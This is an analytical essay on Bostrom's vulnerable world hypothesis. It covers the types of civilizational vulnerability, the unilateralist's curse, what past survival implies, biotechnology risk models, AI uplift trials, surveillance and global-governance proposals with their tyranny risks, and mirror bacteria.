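In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines instead a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, warheads are too fragile to survive a nearby explosion and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond, so whoever attacks first escapes almost unharmed.

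Fear alone could start the war. In an invented example, a country loses 10 if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does, and nothing if peace lasts. If *q* is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *q*, so striking first is better whenever *q* is above 10%. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side a reason to raise its estimate of *q*. If both sides can always retaliate, a country that strikes first also loses 100, so waiting is never worse. Bostrom and van der Merwe add that the trap would be harder to escape if the weapons were easy to hide, because neither government could check whether the other had disarmed.

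In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many people, none of them powerful, each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful and clean energy more expensive. Bostrom suggests a slightly less remote alternative involving chlorofluorocarbons, which are strong greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone. Industry might have found uses for them on a far larger scale, with drastic but delayed effects on the climate.

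Nick Bostrom considers an action that saves each person a certain share of their yearly income but ruins civilization if half the world does it. He asks how large the saving would have to be to tempt that many people, and guesses that less than 1% might be enough. That is under $200 for someone who earns $20,000, but refusing it would make little difference. If four billion people are needed to cause the disaster, one person who refuses removes only about a four-billionth of the harm.

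In a **Type-0** vulnerability, a technology with a hidden danger devastates civilization by accident. Bostrom calls his example "surprising strangelets", after the hypothetical matter that critics feared colliders might produce. He thinks the chance of such a disaster is negligible if the physicists' analysis is sound, so a disaster would more likely result from a flaw in the analysis, like the one behind Castle Bravo.

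Nielsen imagines a whole planet in this position. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, however, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the first experiment would be a Type-0 accident. If the inhabitants learned of the danger in time to avoid that, they would instead have a Type-1 problem, because anyone who wanted to burn the world could do so easily.

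Bostrom counts an accidental catastrophe as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate with everyone else. He explains this with "Castle Bravissimo", in which the first atomic explosion ignites the atmosphere. Suppose careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1%, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The Americans would presumably have wanted everybody to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that a 1% risk would not stop Hitler. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a because rivalry would have pushed them into the test, though they would have been risking devastation rather than intending it. (The fear might have been mistaken. An account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggests that Hitler had heard of a possible runaway reaction and that it may have made him less keen on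 the bomb.) He also puts a race to build superintelligence in this category, if the leading developer has to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

### Who takes the gamble?

| Type | Who acts? | Do they know what they are doing? | Could anyone decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy mass destruction | A few people in the apocalyptic residual | Yes, they intend the destruction | Each could, but any of the others may still act |
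| Type-2a: powerful actors with incentives | A handful of states or developers | Mostly, but they fear waiting more | Yes, at the risk that a rival goes first |
| Type-2b: small harms that add up | Millions or billions of ordinary people | They may know the total harm, and that their share is tiny | Yes, with almost no effect |
| Type-0: hidden danger | Researchers and the governments that back them | No, they think the benefits outweigh the risk | Yes, and it helps if nobody else goes ahead |

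Only Type-0 closely fits the picture of a blind gamble, and not every Type-0 case does. A physicist who has heard of strangelets but can't reliably estimate the danger is betting on unknown odds, whereas the first chemist on Nielsen's planet doesn't know there is a bet. Advice about choosing under uncertainty can help the physicist, but the chemist first needs a reason to suspect a danger.

In the other types, people act on motives and incentives that they understand well enough. A warning about unpredictable effects would be pointless for a man who wants to destroy a city with a bomb. Drivers in the worse-warming world could know exactly how hot it will get and still drive. A government considering a first strike is uncertain about its rival, but it may know precisely what its own missiles will do. Jonas's ban and the maximin rule both apply to someone who could keep humanity safe by refusing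 to gamble, and in these three types there may be no such person.

Before anyone can choose whether to use a technology, researchers choose whether to look for it and whether to publish what they find. They may be gambling blindly even if the people who later use the technology are not. A scientist could reply that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work didn't affect the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money, so most scientists must believe that their work brings it forward at least a little. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology is dangerous until somebody builds a defence. This is a good answer, but it shows only that declining to do or publish the research has some value, which may be small.

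### The unilateralist's curse

A disastrous technology can be deployed even if everyone involved is well-meaning and has nothing to gain. Suppose ten laboratories could each deploy such a technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and deploying it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one deploys it is about 65%. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to about 88%. The calculation is the same as for repeated exposure to ruin, with the number of actors in place of the number of exposures.

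Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. When anyone can act alone, the decision likewise falls to whoever has the highest opinion of the project, even if the average opinion is sensible. Their clearest real case is that of Thomas Austin, a rich landowner who introduced a dozen or two English rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

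The unilateralist's curse is weaker when a project is obviously terrible. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the project's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, there is a 58% chance that at least one of five actors will go ahead. If the harm equals three standard deviations, the chance is under 1%. People gambling on a technology they know little about tend to make large errors, so even a very harmful one may look good to someone.

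The 65% also depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same safety report, and the report has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of deployment is 10%. Experts read the same journals and share many assumptions, so the true figure would usually be between 10% and 65%. The designers of Castle Bravo all worked from the same mistaken belief about lithium-7. Ten teams with that belief would have been about as dangerous as one, even if they had put the decision to a vote, because the vote would have confirmed the error.

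A vote helps a great deal when the errors are independent. If the ten laboratories agree to deploy only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrong deployment falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, which Bostrom and colleagues mention, would reduce the chance from 65% to 10%. Actors who cannot communicate can still set a higher threshold for going ahead, since each knows that if it acts alone, all the others have judged the project worse. In one version of the model, the threshold is almost twice as high for a group of four as for a group of two.

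The same arithmetic applies when anyone can block a good project. Suppose ten governments must all approve a plan to deflect an asteroid, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. The chance that at least one vetoes it is then 65%. Requiring unanimous consent therefore guards against reckless deployment but also makes protective measures harder to agree on.

Strictly speaking, the curse belongs to none of the four types. It isn't Type-0, because a coordinated group would usually have decided not to act, and it isn't Type-2a, because nobody has an incentive to do harm. An example is the person in the easy nukes story who publishes the bomb's secret on principle. He means well but misjudges the consequences in a way that most of his colleagues don't. Honest disagreement alone could therefore lead a world to disaster, if enough people had the power to act on their own opinion.

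*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record favours people who act without permission. It cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that the record does not clearly support more conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they argue that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scholars in earlier centuries were so deferential that a push towards independence did them good. The objection is strong for leaks, heresies and most scientific ideas, where other people can answer a mistake or limit its damage, but much weaker for technologies that might end humanity, because the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

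## Evidence for and against a vulnerable world

So far, no invention has devastated the civilization that made it. That record is some reason to expect that the next invention won't either, and a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace converts the record into a probability.

### What past survival shows

Laplace's rule of succession assumes at the start that every possible rate of failure is equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure,

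P(next trial fails) = 1 / (*n* + 2)

P(at least one failure in the next *m* trials) = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If people have made 1,000 inventions and none was fatal, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%, that the next one is fatal. The chance of at least one fatal invention among the next 1,000 is about 50%. This is lower than the 63% that a constant 0.1% risk would give, because each harmless invention is evidence of safety and lowers the estimated risk.

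Nobody knows how to count inventions, since a bicycle could count as one or as forty. The count matters less than the starting assumption, because the rule gives about even odds of surviving as many more inventions as there have been so far, whatever that number is. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, which gives extra weight to very low and very high rates of catastrophe. It puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.05% for the next invention and 29% for the next 1,000.

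A more serious fault is that the rule treats all inventions alike. A thousand inventions like the corkscrew and the sewing machine are hardly evidence about an engineered germ. If only ten past inventions were powerful enough to threaten civilization, and none has destroyed it, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance, about 8%, that the next such invention will. The answer therefore depends mostly on which inventions one counts.

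The rule also counts an invention as harmless too early. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without devastating civilization, but they still could. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world has been. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. Other experts, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low.

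Humanity's survival so far can't settle whether the world is vulnerable. Suppose two views seem equally credible at first, one giving the world a 50% chance of getting through the Cold War and the other 99%. After the Cold War ends peacefully, the odds should favour the second view by only about two to one. Details of what nearly happened are more informative. For example, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. If he was right, the "safe first strike" was closer to reality than most people believed.

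### The selection effect

Another fault in Laplace's calculation is that only survivors can do it. If a past invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count inventions, so anyone who counts will find no such invention, however dangerous inventing is. Tegmark and Bostrom set out this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and corrected the safety case for the Brookhaven collider to account for it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later called the histories that leave no observers the "anthropic shadow". They concluded that we should place no confidence in past frequencies as a guide to events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

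Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He imagines a woman who fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide and catches only longer fish. Her catch tells her little about small fish, because the net couldn't have held any. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so evidence can be useful even when she couldn't have had different evidence.

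Thomas then imagines a planet where a volcanic eruption may strike before each generation. In the simplest version, any eruption would end all life. Someone in the thousandth generation finds that there have been no eruptions. The planet would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long if the risk were 1% per generation, but a 99% chance if it were 1 in 100,000. A Martian who had watched from safety would conclude that the risk is low, and Thomas thinks the inhabitant should conclude the same.

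If eruptions are only sometimes fatal, survivors will tend to find fewer in their past than the true rate would produce. But a planet that has survived for a long time probably had a low eruption rate. Thomas calculates that these two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair estimate of the true rate.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Someone who takes their own existence for granted will say that survivors were certain to find a record of survival, whatever the risk. Thomas's position seems more reasonable, since it would be odd for the Martian and the inhabitant to disagree about the volcano only because one of them lives beside it, when both know the same history. The dispute matters little for Bostrom's main hypothesis, because civilizational devastation could leave 85% of people alive, and they would certainly know about it.

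Survival is better evidence about natural dangers because the record is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to put an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly risk of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Applying this one-in-ten standard to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century.

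Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked whether the selection effect could have misled them. If a species needs a long time to develop science, its scientists will always find a long past. But where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science must do so quickly, so their scientists would find a short past. When the researchers assumed that science arises by chance at a constant rate, their limits changed by less than a factor of two. Survival stops being evidence only if science requires a fixed and very long time, which they find implausible.

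Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that they cannot give a similar guarantee for dangers that earlier humans never faced. Their method excludes very little when the record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the one-in-ten standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3%. A technology invented next year would have no record to analyze.

### Many people with a small chance each

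Without a record, one can try to build the risk up from its parts. The physician John Sotos did this for biotechnology. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposed that *N* actors can each end civilization and that each has a probability *q* of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the formula for repeated exposure to ruin applies, with *N* × *y* exposures in *y* years:

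P(survival) = (1 − *q*)<sup>*N* × *y*</sup>

If a million people could each destroy civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year, the risk would be about 9.5% a year. Civilization would have an even chance of ending within seven years and an 8% chance of lasting 25. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, easy mass destruction.

To estimate *N*, Sotos counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more articles. He claimed only that a few new discoveries might quickly give 10,000 of these people the power to end civilization. With the same *q*, the chance of that happening within ten years would be 1%. He also imagined hospitals around the world employing a million people to engineer viruses as cancer treatments. To keep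 the ten-year risk down to 1%, *q* would then have to be below one in a billion, which he thought perhaps impossible, given human nature.

Nobody has measured *q*, which includes accidents as well as malice. A large accident has a precedent in the influenza pandemic of 1977, which probably began with a strain that a laboratory had preserved. In 2001 somebody deliberately posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that he was a scientist at an army laboratory. So a trained person will occasionally use a germ to kill. But anthrax doesn't normally pass from one person to another, and someone willing to send it may not want to start a plague. The rate of small attacks can therefore suggest an upper limit on how often people will deliberately try to end civilization, but not a good estimate.

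The result also changes if *q* is uncertain. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be one in five million or zero, the latter because nobody with the necessary skill would do it. The average is still one in ten million, but civilization's chance of lasting 25 years rises from 8% to about 50%. Sotos argued that spreading *q* around its average would make matters worse. That is true if the actors differ from one another, since a single determined one is enough, but not if the uncertainty is about how dangerous they are as a group.

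Sotos's other assumptions mostly exaggerate the danger. He assumes that the weapon never fails and that its first use always ends civilization. Yet Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, appears to have harmed nobody in its attempts to spread germs in the early 1990s. Even a successful attack might fall well short of extinction, because Sotos counts a civilization as ended when it can no longer signal to other stars. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everybody, in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It nevertheless predicts further breakthroughs that will make more devastating weapons possible.

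Even *N* can be hard to count. Sotos puts it at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. But Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that American presidents delegated launch authority several ranks down for much of the Cold War, and notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases while it lasted.

Sotos found some support for his model in the fact that astronomers can see around 10<sup>24</sup> stars but no sign of a civilization near any of them. In his model, only about one civilization in 10<sup>24</sup> survives for 80 times the median lifespan, so astronomers would expect to see no others if biotechnology always spreads to many people. But they would also expect this if life rarely begins or rarely becomes intelligent, so the lack of signs is not much evidence for a vulnerable world.

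### Does AI make more people capable?

If AI could give untrained people the skills of a virologist, *N* might rise very quickly. In 2025 the Virology Capabilities Test put questions about practical laboratory problems to AI models and expert virologists. The experts averaged about 22%, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

An AI model's ability to answer questions does not show how much it helps people do laboratory work, however. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those involved in making a virus. Some had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did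 somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is the better guide to what novices can do, and it is evidence against the claim that the AI of mid-2025 gave them the skills of virologists. But only four or five people in each group finished the sequence, so the trial could have missed a real effect. AI models have also become much more capable since then. And the trial did not test people with some training, the group Sotos was counting, who may be better able to use good advice.

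### Attack and defence

More capable attackers need not make the world more vulnerable if defences also improve, but Sotos doubted that defences would improve fast enough. If there are a million possible biological attacks, and each requires its own defence that takes a year to develop, the danger lasts a million years. Even after a defence is invented, people have to notice the attack, identify the germ, test the remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide in time to do all this. Some threats may have no good remedy. Some biologists fear this about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

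This argument is weakest in assuming that every attack needs its own defence. That is roughly true of vaccines, but a good air filter or mask stops many different germs, including previously unknown ones. A society that relied on such barriers could prepare without knowing which germ it would face.

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens in simple models of ground invasions and hacking when both sides invest more. In both cases, the extra investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later. In an invented example, a program has 100 flaws, and its owner and a hacker search for them separately. The hacker can use only the flaws that the owner has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the hacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds half, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 if each finds 90%, and to about 1 at 99%, because the owner has missed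 so few.

If biology works the same way, the danger is greatest after attackers have begun to use a new technique and before defenders have covered most of the gaps. But biology may be different, because a software company can repair millions of computers overnight and nobody can update human immune systems that way. The models also assume that attackers and defenders increase their investment together. In a Type-1 danger, governments can spend billions on defence against a lone attacker, but a single gap may be enough for the attacker if the germ spreads by itself.

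### Progress, proof and institutions

The most optimistic critics think progress itself provides protection. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of nature allow. New knowledge also makes societies richer, and rich societies can afford vaccines, strong buildings and spare hospital beds. In some economic growth models, societies choose to spend a larger share of their income on safety as they grow richer.

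Even if Deutsch is right about this, the world could still be vulnerable, because a solution may come too late. Suppose every black ball has one antidote in the urn, and people draw the two in random order. The antidote comes first half the time. With ten such pairs, the chance that it comes first every time is 1 in 1,024. If each black ball has nine possible antidotes, any of which is enough, the chance of having one in time for all ten is about 35%. An antidote must also be in use everywhere it is needed, because the dangerous invention may need to work only once.

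But the order of invention isn't random. People work hardest on defences against dangers they can foresee, and general protections such as sanitation existed long before anyone could engineer a germ. This is a good reason to expect far better odds than 1 in 1,024, though it is weaker for dangers that nobody foresees or that leave no time to respond.

Another complaint, raised by Nielsen, is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. Because it sets no date, no number of safe centuries would disprove it. Forecasts with dates are easier to test, though not always easy. Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or a biological error would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him. Covid-19 then killed millions of people, but the outcome of the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which is still disputed. The vulnerable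 world hypothesis may still be true, but its supporters can't point to successful predictions, and the probability people assign to it depends heavily on what they believed beforehand.

Critics also object that inventions in the urn metaphor are independent of institutions, although governments and companies decide which research to fund. This is another fair criticism of the metaphor, but the hypothesis itself accounts for institutions because it concerns a world that stays in the semi-anarchic default condition.

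The harder question is how much institutions would have to change. Concern about access to dangerous germs grew after the anthrax letters, and American laboratories that handle such germs must now have their staff vetted. Bostrom thinks these controls have two weaknesses: other countries may be laxer, and the rules focus on samples even though information increasingly matters more. If modest reforms like these keep working, critics will say that the world was never vulnerable, and Bostrom's supporters could answer that the reforms had moved it just far enough out of the semi-anarchic condition. The definition requires civilization to leave that condition "sufficiently", and neither side can be proved wrong unless somebody specifies in advance how much change is sufficient.

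### The fragile world hypothesis

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, proposed in 2020 that civilization might collapse without any black ball. His fragile world hypothesis holds that technological societies may become so complex, and so dependent on everything working, that a combination of ordinary failures could bring them down. He suggested that this fragility might be inevitable as technology develops, which would make a fragile world one kind of vulnerable world.

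Efficiency can create fragility. Suppose a factory needs 500 parts, and the supplier of each can deliver on 99.9% of days. If the suppliers fail independently, the factory has every part on only about 61% of days. With two independent suppliers for each part, that rises to 99.95%. But a second supplier costs money every day and is useful only occasionally, so a competitor without one can charge less until something goes wrong. When a whole economy saves money this way, a failure in one place can stop production in many others. This resembles Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, in which small harms add up, but it doesn't require a new invention.

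Fragility would also make Sotos's danger worse. He noted that a weapon might not have to kill many people if it disrupted the industries and infrastructure on which a crowded planet depends. The two hypotheses differ most when there is no attacker, because better policing could stop someone from releasing a germ but would not help an economy that lacks spare capacity.

There is plenty of evidence that individual industries are fragile, but much less that civilization is. During the Covid-19 pandemic, car factories stood idle for lack of computer chips, and hospitals ran short of masks. But most people in rich countries could still buy food, and manufacturers found new suppliers or expanded production. Governments, banks and electricity grids kept running, so the pandemic did not test whether the world could recover if several of them failed at once.

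## Proposed protections and their own dangers

Spare capacity can help an economy survive ordinary failures, but it won't stop an attack by somebody who wants to destroy a city or by a government that fears a rival's first strike. Bostrom considers four protections against such dangers: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals closely enough to stop any attack, and giving a global authority the power to make states cooperate. None works against every type of vulnerability.

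| Protection | Type-1: easy mass destruction | Type-2a: powerful actors with incentives | Type-2b: small harms that add up | Type-0: hidden danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting technology | Can delay it | Can delay it | Can delay it | Helps only if somebody suspects the danger |
| Changing motives | Hardly helps | Helps, since few actors need to change | Helps only if the temptation is small | Doesn't help, since nobody means harm |
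| Preventive policing | The main protection | Little help, and might make war worse | Sometimes helps, if states agree on the rules | Little help |
| Global governance | Needed if some states won't police | The main protection | The main protection | Helps only if somebody suspects the danger |

Policing and global governance are the most powerful of the four protections, but they do least about hidden dangers, which are the closest to a blind gamble. A world authority could forbid a fatal experiment only if it had reason to suspect that the experiment was dangerous.

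### Restricting technology

Bostrom thinks it unrealistic to stop inventive work almost everywhere on Earth, and adds that success would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He is more hopeful about giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes a secret bomb programme easier to run, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that.

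Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. Suppose a technique for making deadly germs will arrive in ten years and a good defence in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 2% risk of disaster. The risk over the five-year gap is about 10%. If governments delay the technique by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 2%.

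The policy requires some foresight about which inventions are dangerous. It could not work in the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, where nobody can guess a ball's colour before drawing it, but in practice people can often guess. Few would dispute that biological weapons are dangerous or that better disease monitoring is protective. Other inventions are harder to judge because they could both protect and harm. A cheaper way to manufacture vaccines might also make it cheaper to grow a virus, and a technique for cooling the climate could rescue harvests after a huge volcanic eruption or let one reckless group alter the weather for everybody.

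Even when the danger is clear, a clumsy rule may slow research that protects people. In 2025 American agencies suspended 40 research projects that might have made germs more dangerous. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were studies of antibodies with no direct connection to a germ. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy that followed in 2026 might prove either too loose or too strict. Rules also restrain only those who obey them, so if an international body banned laser enrichment, electricity companies would comply, but a government that wanted a bomb might not.

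The approach also does not solve a permanent danger. If attackers keep the advantage no matter how far technology advances, a delay only postpones the disaster. Bostrom still thinks a delay is worthwhile because it leaves time for other measures.

### Changing motives

Making people less destructive would do little to reduce the risk if mass destruction were easy. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction if they could, would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, since a few remaining attackers might be enough. Screening can help for a while if the weapon is difficult to use at first. For example, if only the staff of certain laboratories could make it, careful hiring might keep it from the wrong person for a few years.

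Motives matter more when the danger comes from a few states. Bostrom remarks that a "safe first strike" would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. When billions of people each do a little harm, greater altruism helps only in a narrow range of cases. If most people would now ruin the climate to save 1% of their income, and a moral revival raised that threshold to 2%, it would prevent disaster only if the actual saving were between 1% and 2%.

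### The High-tech Panopticon

Preventive policing has to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual all tried to use an easily made weapon and the police stopped 99% of them, so that 80 succeeded. Civilization might survive, terribly damaged, if each of the 80 destroyed one city. But if the weapon were a germ that kills billions, even one success would be too many. To have a 99% chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

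To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the video and may question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and the officers are themselves monitored for abuse by software and human supervisors. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of what else such a system could do.

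He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the savings on crime, courts and prisons might exceed that cost.

The financial cost does not include the harm caused by mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged each person once in ten years, officers would have to review over two million false alarms a day. Bostrom also mentions a cruder policy of locking up anyone with a greater than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

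Surveillance at home can't stop governments from attacking each other, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their citizens. He looks to global governance to address that danger. An effective global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. It could also compel states to police their citizens. Bostrom writes that if one person anywhere could start a plague that kills billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse, even a well-run one that valued its citizens' privacy.

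Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Many readers take this as a recommendation, but he offers no verdict on whether the changes would be good overall. He says little about how hard they would be to make and almost nothing about their drawbacks, which he considers well known. These omissions are reasonable for one paper, but anyone deciding whether to build the Panopticon would have to weigh the difficulties and drawbacks too.

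### The danger of a permanent tyranny

The main drawback is that a government with these powers might become impossible to remove. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes softened or collapsed partly because their leaders died and milder ones succeeded them, and partly because people could see that life was better in freer and richer countries. Under a world state, people would have no foreign countries to compare with their own, and better surveillance would help the government find dissenters before they could organise. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. That figure is his personal estimate, but his account of why tyrannies end doesn't depend on it.

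Robin Hanson, also an economist, worries that a world government could decay as well as become cruel. Large organisations tend to become rigid with age, and rivals usually replace those that do. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep decaying. Cremer and Kemp fear that warnings of extinction will justify emergency powers, and they would rather have citizens decide democratically which risks to run. *Endgame Philosophy* describes a scenario in which several authorities claim different emergencies at once, and each uses extrajudicial methods against the people it blames.

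Other critics doubt that a world state would reduce the danger from technology. Having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to solve it. Many states pay farmers subsidies that waste money and harm the environment, because farmers are better organised than taxpayers. Rulers who feared revolt would also want the most destructive weapons for themselves, and might suppress harmless inventions that could make others rich and powerful. On this account, a world state created to prevent one existential catastrophe could cause another by making stagnation permanent.

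The danger of tyranny is more serious because humanity could recover from the civilizational devastation in Bostrom's main hypothesis, but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some invention devastates civilization this century, and that one in ten such disasters would be permanent. The existential risk is then 2%. A surveillance state that prevented all these disasters, but had a 3% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would raise the existential risk to 3%. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's whole future should therefore reject it, though someone concerned mainly with the people now alive might still choose it, since it would remove a 20% chance of a disaster that might kill over a billion people.

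Bostrom replies that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. They could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone uses it, and show each official only the information a case requires. He also argues that a carefully designed system built in calm times might prevent a far worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. This last reply is the strongest, given how governments have behaved after terrorist attacks, but it holds only if the system's safeguards last. Bostrom concedes that building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

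He also recommends starting with narrower measures, most of which monitor particular activities rather than whole populations. Laboratories could vet and monitor staff who work with dangerous germs, and protect those who report abuses. A few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA-printing machine. These companies could check who is buying and whether the sequence belongs to a known germ. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy on screening such orders by late November 2026. Better air filters and disease monitoring don't require supervising anyone's behaviour.

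These measures cover only some dangers, and Bostrom warns that their protection may be temporary. They would be useless against a hypothetical bomb made of glass and a battery, but the dangers people can actually describe mostly depend on rare skills, special equipment or a few suppliers. As long as that remains true, narrow measures can achieve a good deal without a world state, and people can repeal them if they prove mistaken.

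### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of such molecules.

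In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not stop it either. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists had once had a long-term goal of making mirror organisms, but changed their minds while preparing the 299-page report that accompanied the warning. The group thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

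The scientists did not claim certainty. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, and KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers thought its reversed structure might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. The scientists therefore said, according to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be unusually dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects but wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue.

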